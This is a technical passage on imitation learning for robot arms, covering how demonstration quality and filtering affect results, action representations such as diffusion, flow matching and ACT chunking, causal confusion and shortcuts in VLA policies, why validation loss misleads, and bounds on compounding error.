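*Coverage* is the range of situations in the dataset. Li and colleagues estimated it from how much the arm's position varies. This estimate can show whether the arm visited many places, but not whether the operator ever dropped the object and picked it up again. A team that wants such recoveries in its data has to look for them or record them deliberately.

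### Why clean data can lack recoveries

Suppose an operator reaches for the collar of a shirt, misses, backs off and grips it on the second try. The episode is longer than a clean one, has more abrupt changes of direction and includes an extra gripper opening. Its actions are also less consistent, because near the collar the arm sometimes moves forwards and sometimes backwards. Most quality measures therefore give this episode a lower score, even though it may be the only one that shows what to do after a miss.

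The data from Li and colleagues show a milder form of this conflict. Except on the pump task, hand guidance produced more consistent actions, while teleoperation covered more varied positions. They also mixed hand-guided demonstrations with virtual-reality ones, and report that the best mixed policies did 20% better on average than policies trained on one kind. In the glass task, though, mixing raised the success rate only from 70% with hand guidance alone to 75%, or one more success in twenty trials.

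Recovering from mistakes can make a large difference to how often a policy succeeds. Cowling trained two copies of Diffusion Policy on the same 100 demonstrations, with different random seeds. Both missed the ball on nearly every first grasp. One later reached the ball in 7 of 10 attempts and succeeded in 6. The other reached it in 2 of 20 and never succeeded.

If a recording includes the missed grasp as well as the recovery, the policy learns both. The operator can avoid this by putting the robot in the bad position before starting to record. The policy then learns the recovery without the mistake, much as ALVINN did from shifted images. Theory also supports deliberately spreading out the data when actions are continuous.

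### Skilled and mixed operators

The standard early evidence on operator skill comes from robomimic, a set of simulated and real robot tasks presented in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations per task. Six others recorded 50 each, and the team rated two of them "better", two "okay" and two "worse". The table shows the success rates of two policies on a simulated task in which the robot puts a square nut on a rod. Plain cloning uses only the current observation, while the other policy uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations.

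| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from worse operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from okay operators | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All 300 from the six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 from the one skilled operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Whether a demonstration helps or harms can depend on the learner. Adding 100 poor demonstrations to 100 good ones lowered the success rate of plain cloning by 12 percentage points but raised that of the policy with memory by about 7. This may be because earlier observations help the network distinguish between operators' styles, but the experiment doesn't test this.

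Both policies did best with the 200 demonstrations from one skilled person, even though the mixed set was larger. A team with a limited budget has good reason to train its operators before recording at scale. The smaller differences are less certain, because Mandlekar and colleagues reported each policy's best success rate during training, which tends to favour lucky results.

### When filtering helps

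Since skill matters, it seems natural to score the demonstrations and drop the worst. In *Learning from the Best* (2026), Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui argue for scoring by smoothness, and their filtered data often matched or beat the full dataset with far fewer demonstrations. Accepting such a result also requires knowing whether a random subset of the same size would have done as well.

*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered demonstrations with both a random subset and the full set, using robomimic's mixed-skill demonstrations and mainly Diffusion Policy. On the square-nut task, filtering did better than random selection but not better than keeping everything. The policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded in 79.7% of rollouts, compared with 77.6% for the half with the least jerk, 76.5% for the shortest half and 70.7% for a random half.

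None of their filtered sets beat the full data by a statistically significant margin after they corrected for multiple comparisons. A modest benefit is still possible. The best set, which kept three quarters of the demonstrations, reached 82.4%, and the 95% interval for its difference from the full data runs from −0.9 to +6.4 percentage points.

Selecting demonstrations for diversity gave worse results than selecting at random when only a quarter of the data was kept. Policies trained on one such method's selection succeeded in 41.7% of attempts at the square-nut task, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. On an easier task, moving a can, the figures were 74.0% and 94.7%. Of the 75 square-nut demonstrations the method kept, 51 came from the less skilled operators and two from the most skilled. It evidently favoured unusual movements, which less skilled operators make more often. Xu and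 colleagues adapted the method from earlier work and left out some of its steps, so the original might do better.

Some scores don't measure what their description suggests. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), rank demonstrations by the total power in the frequency spectrum of the gripper's position, and treat lower totals as better. Xu and colleagues showed that this total, W, reduces to

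$$W = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x(t)\|^2 = T^2\,\overline{\|x\|^2}$$

where T is the number of frames and x(t) the gripper's position. The bar denotes an average over the episode. This follows from Parseval's identity, which relates the total power in a spectrum to the sum of the squared values. One could shuffle the frames into a random order without changing W, so it cannot detect jerkiness. The average squared position hardly varies between demonstrations of the same task, which means that the ranking depends almost entirely on length. On the square-nut task, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.999. Length is a reasonable guide to skill, since better operators finish sooner, but a team can measure it without a spectrum.

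The way a team tests its policies can make filtering demonstrations appear to help. Xu and colleagues first evaluated the policies several times during training and reported the best result. By that measure, keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they evaluated only the final policies from the same training runs, with four times as many rollouts, the success rate was 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the filtered data.

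Whether filtering works also depends on what is wrong with the data. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, deliberately damaged 40% of the demonstrations in a simple simulation and tested seven scores computed without the labels. When the damage was mostly shaking, noise or an early cut-off, a general outlier-detection method raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%, almost the 72.0% that perfect filtering achieved. These success rates varied widely between training runs, so the exact gain is uncertain.

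Bedi's other kind of damage was a wrong action at an important moment, with the gripper opening while it carried the object. Perfect filtering would have raised success from 36.0% to 62.7%, but filtering with the best quality score, which compared each demonstration's whole path with its nearest neighbours, reached only 48.0%. Smoothness did worse than chance, ranking a damaged demonstration above a good one about three times out of four. A simple check that the object had arrived would probably have caught these failures. A bad habit is harder to catch when the episode still ends in success.

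In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), Bedi tested choosing a suitable score for each phase of a task, such as reaching or inserting. This was never the best of the three strategies compared, and it was the worst on two of three tasks.

Some methods estimate how much each demonstration affects the trained policy, a quantity called *influence*. In *Quality over Quantity* (2026), one such method outperformed filters based on states and actions by up to 23.2% in simulation and up to 30.0% on real robots. Xu and colleagues tested a different influence method, which reached 77.2% with half the square-nut data. This was higher than the result with a random half, though not significantly after correction, and lower than the result with the full dataset. Scoring the demonstrations took about 36 hours on a graphics processor before training.

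Removing a known fault from demonstrations is safer than removing the demonstrations that score low. Cowling's demonstrations began with a median of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy learned this pause, and in 106 of 110 attempts the arm never started. After Cowling cut the idle opening from every demonstration, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts. The Diffusion Policy results in the earlier table come from the trimmed data.

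All those demonstrations had the same fault, so ranking them against each other would not have revealed it. More of the same data didn't help either. The policy trained on the untrimmed recordings succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, even with 200 demonstrations. SmolVLA, also trained on untrimmed data, failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts. ACT and π0.5 always started, and Cowling's data don't fully explain why.

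### Labelling poor data instead of discarding it

A team can also keep poor demonstrations and give the policy labels that mark them as poor. Ai and colleagues did this for π0.7, whose training data include failed episodes and the rollouts of earlier models. Each episode has a speed label, which is its length rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, and a quality score from 1 to 5. A third label marks the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. People assign the quality and mistake labels, while the speed label comes from the recording.

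The model receives the labels as input, along with the camera images and the instruction. It therefore learns what operators do in a given situation at each quality level, such as 2 or 5, rather than what they do on average, and it can still use what episodes of different quality have in common. During training, the team leaves out all the labels 15% of the time and occasionally leaves out individual ones, so the model also learns to work without them.

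At run time, the team always requests quality 5 and no mistakes. For speed, it requests an episode length at the 15th percentile for the task, which is fast but within the range of the training data. The model generates an action by refining random noise in steps. To strengthen the request, the team can compare the refinement with and without the labels at each step, then push the action further in the direction that the labels shift it.

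To test whether the labels make poor data useful, Ai and colleagues graded their human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality. They trained models from scratch, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it. Performance kept improving with labels as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, but could get worse without them as poorer demonstrations were added.

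This is good evidence that the harm came from mixing the demonstrations without labelling them, since both sets of models were trained on the same recordings. In a separate test that included making espresso and building boxes, removing the labels made π0.7 worse at every task, especially in successes per hour. The labels also let π0.7 learn from rollouts of specialist policies trained with RL, and it matched those policies on several tasks.

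The experiment used one kind of laundry and a five-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that labels would help a small policy trained on a hundred demonstrations. A small team could still try the speed label, which takes no effort to produce.

### When more beats better

Adding demonstrations helps most while the policy still fails in situations that the data barely cover, as ACT did with 12 or 25 demonstrations. Filtering is risky at that stage because it shrinks an already small dataset and may remove the few examples of recovering from mistakes. Imperfect demonstrations are also worth adding when their faults are random wobbles, or when the policy can use memory or labels to tell good behaviour from bad.

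Demonstration quality matters more when the faults are systematic. If every recording starts with a pause, or was made with a different gripper from the robot's, more of the same data mostly repeats the problem. Quality also matters more for a simple policy whose only input is the current observation and which cannot distinguish a skilled operator from a clumsy one.

For a new task, a reasonable plan is to record about fifty varied demonstrations with a practised operator, check them for shared faults, and train a policy before collecting more. If the policy fails in situations the demonstrations don't cover, the next batch should cover them. If it fails in situations they cover well, the team should first examine the recordings and the training recipe. The team should then compare a policy trained on any filtered dataset with policies trained on the full data and on a random subset of the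 same size, using far more than ten rollouts for each.

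## Fitting a policy and what a low training error hides

Once the demonstrations are ready, a team must choose what the network outputs and which loss measures the distance between that output and the expert's action. Both choices affect what the robot does when experts act differently in the same situation. A policy can fail on the robot even if a well-chosen loss is very low on both the training demonstrations and ones kept out of training.

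### How squared error steers into an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a post. Half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right, and nothing in the observation shows which way they will go. If left is negative, a policy that always predicts the angle x has an average squared error of

$$\tfrac12(x+30)^2+\tfrac12(x-30)^2 = x^2+900$$

The error is smallest at x = 0, so the trained policy drives into the post. Steering 30 degrees to either side would be safe, but it gives an error of 1,800, twice the error at x = 0. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because they have the same average.

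Absolute error behaves differently from squared error when the split is uneven. If 60% of demonstrators go right, squared error gives 6 degrees right, probably still a collision, while absolute error gives 30 degrees right. With an even split, every angle between −30 and 30 degrees has the same absolute error, so the middle scores no worse than going left or right. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues used absolute error for ACT, one of the policies in Cowling's ball test, because they found it modelled action sequences more precisely (*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, 2023).

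### Outputs that can represent both choices

One solution is to divide the steering range into bins and train the network with cross-entropy to give each bin a probability. The bins at −30 and 30 each get about one half, and the policy picks one at random. But the width of the bins limits precision, and the number of possible actions grows quickly with the number of commands. Ten bins for each of 14 joint commands give 10¹⁴ possible actions. A network that chooses each command separately doesn't have to consider every combination, but it may combine half of one manoeuvre with half of another.

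A policy can also switch between courses of action from one moment to the next. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. A policy with discretised actions did not keep to one side, while another that represented actions as a mixture of bell curves was biased toward one side.

Their own method trains a network to remove noise from actions. Training takes a sequence of demonstrated actions, adds random noise of a random strength, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy actions and the observation. The loss is the squared error of the predicted noise. To act, the policy then goes through these steps:

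1. It encodes the latest camera images.
2. It draws random numbers in place of an action sequence.
3. It estimates the noise in that sequence, subtracts part of it and adds a little fresh noise.
4. It repeats the third step with less and less noise until a clean sequence remains.
5. The robot executes the first few actions, and the policy starts again with new images.

The third step follows the formula

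$$A^{k-1}=\alpha\big(A^{k}-\gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^{k},k)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

where O is the observation, A^k the sequence with k rounds still to go, and ε_θ the network's estimate of the noise. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and σ. On real robots, Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training but only 10 rounds at run time, which took a tenth of a second. Executing eight actions before looking again worked best on most tasks.

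Squared error does no harm here because the network also receives the noisy action, which hints at whether the original was left or right. If the noisy angle is −20 and the noise is weak, the original was almost certainly −30, so the noise was +10 and subtracting it gives −30. While the noise is strong, the estimate is a compromise between left and right, but as the noise weakens, the angle settles on one side.

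*Flow matching* works similarly but is simpler to write down. Training draws random noise z and a demonstrated action a, picks a point between them, and has the network predict the direction a − z. At run time, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

### Whether robots need this flexibility

Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks, and said a key advantage of their method was that it could represent several ways of acting. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues tested that explanation on 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). They trained ordinary regression policies, which output a single action, with the same networks as flow-matching policies. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that required high precision.

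Pan and colleagues also replaced the flow policy's action with the average of 64 sampled actions. This should have failed badly if the policy had learned two separate routes, but the success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on the T-block task and from 80% to 76% on a precise tool-hanging task. They suggest that conflicting demonstrations rarely share nearly the same observation. The images and joint positions differ slightly each time, so even a regression policy can learn to go left in one case and right in another. On a toy problem with truly conflicting data, regression did predict an action between the demonstrated ones.

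On the tool-hanging task, flow matching kept an advantage (72% against 64%) even when the demonstrations came from a program that always acted the same way in the same situation. Pan and colleagues attribute this to refining the action in several steps, with noise added during training. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) also shows that diffusion can help when the expert has only one way of acting.

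ACT's results suggest that human variation can still matter. During training, a second network compresses each demonstrated sequence into a "style" variable and passes it to the policy, so the policy has less need to average over styles. At run time, the variable is set to zero. Removing this component made almost no difference with scripted demonstrations in simulation, but with human ones it cut the success rate from 35.3% to 2%.

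A diffusion policy may avoid steering between two demonstrated routes but still rarely use one of them. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes, yet in all ten training runs the policy used one direction in nearly all its rollouts. This is harmless if either direction works, but a team that needs both, perhaps in case one is blocked, should test for both.

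### Action chunks, from ACT to current VLAs

Zhao and colleagues recorded demonstrations at fifty steps a second, so an 8-to-14-second task had 400 to 700 steps. Their method, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), uses four camera images and the current joint positions to predict the next k actions for both arms. The robot executes all k actions before ACT takes new observations and predicts again. With k = 100, ACT predicts once every two seconds, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

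In simulation, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 or 400, probably because the robot reacted too rarely and long sequences are harder to predict. To smooth the transitions between chunks, ACT can also predict a new chunk at every step and average the overlapping predictions for the same moment, with the most weight on the oldest. This added 3.3 percentage points to the success rate. On real robots, ACT succeeded in 64% to 96% of attempts at five tasks, such as inserting a battery, after 50 demonstrations of each. It succeeded in only 20% of attempts at threading a cable tie, which was hard to make out in the images.

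Chunks also help with pauses. While an operator holds still, successive images look the same, so a policy that predicts one action from the current image has no information about when to move again. A chunk longer than the pause includes the movement that ends it. This may partly explain why ACT always started in Cowling's tests. Its chunks lasted 3.3 seconds, longer than the typical 2.8-second pause at the start of a demonstration, while Diffusion Policy executed only 0.8 seconds at a time. It can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5 also always started, with chunks of 1.7 seconds.

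π0.7, a current VLA described by Ai and colleagues, combines chunking with flow matching. A network of about four billion parameters, pretrained on images and text, processes recent camera images, joint positions and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the larger one's internal activations to turn noise into a chunk of continuous actions. The larger network is trained separately to predict discretised actions with cross-entropy, and the action expert's training signal does not change it. VLAs often execute only part of each chunk before producing another.

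### Copying a by-product of the expert's action

In *causal confusion*, a policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's behaviour almost perfectly, because braking lasts for many frames. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it never starts braking. If the dashboard is masked, the policy has to rely on the road instead and drives better.

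Held-out demonstrations don't expose this mistake, because the driver controlled the light in those recordings too. To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several control tasks. In the video game Pong, it appeared as a number on the screen. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, they had a lower held-out loss but scored worse when they played.

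De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's simulated driving results. A policy given the car's recent path as well as the current view had a lower held-out error than one given only the current view (perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to train one network with randomly hidden inputs, so that it can act on any subset of them, and then search for the subset that causes the expert's actions. The search uses either the total reward from trial runs or the expert's answers in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. Trial runs also solved the problem in Pong, but asking the expert was ineffective in the video games. The method needs observations that separate cleanly into distinct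 factors, and both kinds of search need data beyond the original recordings.

Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work instead blamed a shift in the observations, caused by feedback from the policy's own actions. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the brake-light rule fails only once the policy controls the light. The paper also notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to the expert, and that none of the case-specific fixes has been shown to work on another case.

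### Shortcuts in large robot models

Pretraining on images and text has not removed the problem. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations of putting objects into containers. They then made the gripper close on nothing, and in 82% of trials the robot lifted its arm anyway. In the demonstrations, a lift had always followed closing the gripper, so the policy could fit them without learning to check for an object. With twice as many demonstrations, the rate was still 80%.

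Liu and colleagues then inserted distracting objects into the wrist-camera images, away from the gripper's path. They also wrote more detailed instructions and added segments of random motion and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did. The share of empty grasps followed by a lift fell to 24%, while the robot still lifted 92% of the objects it had grasped. Overall success rose from 42% to 84%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but these differences are far too large to be chance. Relabelling can't create a missing behaviour, though, so if nobody recorded the gripper reopening after an empty grasp, the policy has no example of it.

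Removing the input that carries a misleading cue can make a policy perform worse. An object near the wrist camera diverted the original policy in 68% of trials, and removing that camera cut the rate to 12%. However, the policy then selected the correct object in only 48% of trials, down from 88%, and overall success fell to 26%.

The instruction itself can also have little influence on the policy. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why this barely affects the training loss, using the inequality

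$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\;\le\;H(\ell\mid v)$$

where a is the action, v the image, ℓ the instruction, and H the uncertainty that remains about one quantity when the others are known. The left side is how much the best achievable loss rises if the policy ignores the instruction. The right side is how hard it is to guess the instruction from the image. If every picture of a full sink comes with "wash the dishes", that uncertainty is close to zero, and so is the penalty for ignoring the words. The policy may then start washing up when someone asks it to fetch a cup.

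*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes a training method that gives language more influence without removing visual information. But a policy can rely too much on the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) studies models that keep following associations with the instruction after the target has moved, and finds that making language more influential does not necessarily help them reach it. Models can also use shortcuts to track progress through a task. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models used the number of remaining objects to judge which step came next. With one burger left to pack, they skipped it and moved on to the fries.

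### When the expert responds to something the learner lacks

A policy can also fail because its observations don't contain the reason for the expert's action, as with the hidden shirt seam. If an operator backs off when they feel a key catch in a lock, but the images look the same whether or not it catches, the policy's error at that moment stays high on both training and held-out demonstrations.

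Training error can also be misleadingly low. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the missing reason as a hidden cause of both the expert's action and what the learner observes next. In the brake light example, the hidden cause is a hazard that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. In the key example, the arm's first backward movement could play the same role as the light. A policy could accurately predict that an arm already moving back will continue, but never start the movement itself.

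The direct remedy is to add a sensor for the missing information, such as force or torque at the wrist. Alternatively, the operator can work with only the learner's observations, so that the demonstrations depend on nothing else. However, a sensor adds hardware, and an operator without touch may perform worse.

What the team records as the action also matters. Zhao and colleagues record the positions of the operator's control arms, not the robot's. The difference between the two positions determines how hard the robot pushes, so the recordings reflect the force the operator applied. The policy must still use images and joint positions to determine when to apply that force.

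### Comparing held-out error with rollouts

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured how well the ball-picking policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations predicted their success in 930 rollouts. The policies train on different losses, so Cowling also compared their final actions with the demonstrator's.

Within each type of policy, lower error went with higher success, but no more strongly than the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed more often. Across types, policies with lower error generally succeeded less often. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

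Part of that reversal comes from measuring ACT's error over 100 future steps and Diffusion Policy's over 24, since errors grow further into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, because Cowling measured both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Most of the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

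Held-out demonstrations can't reveal a policy's failure to start moving, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Standing still even lowers the held-out error during the initial pause, when it is the correct prediction. Removing those pauses slightly raised Diffusion Policy's held-out error, even though the arm then started in most rollouts.

For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the held-out loss is misleading in another way. In Cowling's runs, it rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error of the final actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. The loss averages over every noise level, and a network that has memorised its training actions makes confident mistakes at many of those levels, even as its final actions improve. Stopping when the held-out loss was lowest would have ended every such run a tenth of the way through.

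Action error can also be lower for the worse policy, as in the steering example. A policy that randomly goes left or right will match a held-out demonstrator half the time and be 60 degrees off the other half. Its average squared error is 1,800, compared with 900 for the policy that hits the post.

A team can check its own policy in four steps:

1. Before training, set aside whole demonstrations. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so setting aside random frames would make the test too easy.
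2. Measure the error of the policy's final actions on both training and held-out demonstrations, over the same number of future steps for every policy.
3. Run several dozen rollouts in the conditions of the recordings, and note whether the robot started and where it failed.
4. If the failures suggest a shortcut, change one cue at a time, for example by moving the target or making the gripper close on nothing.

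The fourth step also works without a robot. Liu and colleagues edit held-out observations, some in ways that should leave the action unchanged and others in ways that should change it by a known amount. If R is the unwanted response to the first kind of edit and S the share of the required change that the policy makes after the second, the score is

$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores an input has S = 0 and scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures in robot tests of shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

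The table lists likely explanations for each pattern. Cowling's evidence comes from one task on one arm, so a team should confirm an explanation before collecting more data.

| Prediction error | Rollouts | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low in training, high on held-out data | Fail, especially in new positions | Too few or too similar demonstrations | Add varied demonstrations |
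| High on both | Fail at the same decision | Missing information, conflicting demonstrations or too little training | Have an operator work from the policy's observations alone |
| High on held-out data | Succeed | Several valid ways to act | Judge the policy by its rollouts |
| Low on both | Never start, or freeze | Pauses in the data | Trim the pauses or lengthen the chunks |
| Low on both | Repeat a habit when the scene calls for something else | Causal confusion or another shortcut | Change the suspected cue alone |
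| Low on both | Start well, then drift into unfamiliar situations | Compounding error | Record corrections in those situations |
| Low on both | Fail only in different lighting or surroundings | Conditions that the recordings don't cover | Repeat the test in the original conditions |
| Held-out loss rises, action error falls | Not yet tested | Normal for diffusion and flow matching | Continue training, then run rollouts |

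## How small errors grow over a long task

How much compounding error costs a policy depends on the length of the task and on whether the policy can recover from a mistake.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the classic limit on this cost, assuming each step costs between 0 and 1. If a cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations the expert visits, its expected total cost over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most εH².

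Until its first mistake, the policy faces the same situations as the expert would, so its chance of making any mistake in H steps is at most εH. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and at worst it incurs a cost of 1 on each of the H steps. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this total cost gives an upper bound of εH × H = εH².

To see how close a policy can come to this limit, suppose that ε is 0.001 at every step, the expert's cost is zero and nothing can undo a mistake. The policy then pays 1 on the step of its first mistake and on every later step. By step t it has gone wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, so its expected cost is

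$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)=H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

The table compares this with two milder cases and with the bound.

| Steps (H) | Mistakes are permanent | A second mistake cancels the first | Each mistake costs only its own step | Bound (εH²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 284 | 1 | 1,000 |

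Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss from permanent mistakes. By 1,000 steps, growth has slowed because the policy can't lose more than the whole task. Recovering by luck evidently helps very little. The figures for cancelling mistakes use a formula from a sequence-prediction example cited by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

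On the shorter tasks, permanent mistakes lose about half as many steps as the bound allows, because they happen halfway through on average. A policy that makes all its mistakes on the first step loses the full εH². If its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001, it has a 10% chance of failing at the start and losing all 100 steps, an average loss of 10 steps.

Hugging Face's shirt-folding demonstrations last about 2,500 frames. A policy that went wrong on one frame in a thousand would complete a demonstration of that length without a mistake only 8% of the time, though not every departure from the operator's action ruins a shirt.

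### Mistakes that an expert could undo

*Recoverability* describes how much loss a single wrong action causes if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a gripper misses a collar, an operator can back off and try again, losing perhaps fifty frames, but the operator can't save the attempt if the robot knocks a glass off the table. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest such loss and prove that the learner's extra loss is at most uεH. With u = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 1 over 1,000 steps, compared with 368 when mistakes are permanent.

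However, this ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and cloning doesn't directly reduce that rate. To address this, methods such as DAgger have the expert say what to do in those situations.

Even a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches can be misleading. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert would keep going straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore disagree with the expert less often than one that stays on the road.

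### Success stage by stage

In a task with distinct stages, successful stages are often easier to count than wrong actions. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time and any failure spoils the attempt, the robot completes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its attempts. To complete 90%, it must succeed at each stage about 99% of the time.

Retries help a lot. If the robot can detect a failed stage and try it once more, again with a 95% chance of success, each stage succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 97.5%, provided a failed attempt leaves things no worse than before. Multiplying the stages' success rates is also correct only if the result of one stage doesn't affect the difficulty of the next, and it often does. A slightly crooked first fold may count as a success but make the second fold harder.

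### How cloning can escape quadratic growth

The εH² bound treats the error rate as given. But a longer demonstration also contains more of the expert's decisions, so a policy trained on it may make fewer mistakes per step. Foster and colleagues therefore asked how the learner's shortfall depends on the number of demonstrations, n. Their main result needs four assumptions:

- Training uses log loss, which means choosing the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability.
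- The expert's own policy is among those that training can choose from.
- One policy, with the same parameters, acts at every time step.
- The expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's shortfall in reward then satisfies

$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{learner})\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from and R is the most reward that one attempt can earn. If each step earns up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward is normalised so that R = 1, length drops out altogether. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, for example, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most about a tenth of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The corresponding older bound has an extra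 factor of H.

The improvement comes from treating a whole demonstration as one sample. The probability that a policy produces a particular demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions, multiplied by factors that depend only on the environment. The sum of the steps' log losses therefore measures how well the policy fits the whole demonstration. Standard statistical theory then gives a bound, which depends on n but not on H, on how far the learner's distribution over entire attempts can be from the expert's.

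The next step of the proof uses the probability, ρ, that the learner and expert disagree at least once during an attempt. The learner earns the same reward as the expert in attempts without a disagreement and loses at most R in the others, so its expected shortfall is at most Rρ. ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both are in the same situations until they first disagree. The proof can therefore move from the expert's situations to the learner's without the extra factor of H.

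The two bounds are compatible. Suppose n demonstrations are enough for the policy to disagree with the expert in only 2% of attempts. If each of those attempts contains one wrong action, the error rate per step, ε, is 0.02/H, and εH² is 0.02H. If the policy is wrong at every step of those attempts, ε is 0.02, but the total loss is still at most 0.02H because the policy matches the expert in the other 98%. Quadratic growth requires ε to stay fixed as the task gets longer while the mistakes are spread over more attempts.

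If the policy had separate parameters for every time step, log|Π| would grow in proportion to H and the extra factor of H would return. The choice of loss also matters, because training rarely fits every demonstration exactly. A policy trained to minimise the number of wrong actions can achieve a similar guarantee when the fit is exact, but a small training error can bring back the factor of H. With log loss, the guarantee worsens only in proportion to that error.

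### Experts who act at random

When the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an operator chooses between two grips at the start of a task, and the good grip earns a point on every later step while the bad one earns nothing. To match the operator's average score, the policy must learn how often the operator uses each grip, but each demonstration shows only one choice. After 100 demonstrations, the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points. If the policy uses the good grip five percentage points less often than the operator does, it loses 5 points of reward over 100 steps and 50 over 1,000. Keeping the loss at 5 in the longer task requires an estimate ten times as precise, which takes about 10,000 demonstrations.

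Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this quadratic growth in general, even one that consults the expert during training. Random choices do much less harm when they barely affect the outcome, as when an operator can pass a post on the left or right and both ways are clear. If no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, the number of demonstrations needed again grows linearly with H.

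### Experiments with longer tasks

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues varied H from 50 to 500 in two standard simulations and kept the range of total reward constant. In Walker2d, six continuous commands control a two-legged figure that walks to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. The experts were networks trained by RL, which the team made deterministic by removing the randomness from their actions. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

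In Walker2d, the shortfall depended little on the task length H. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as H increased, possibly because a longer game provides more frames to learn from.

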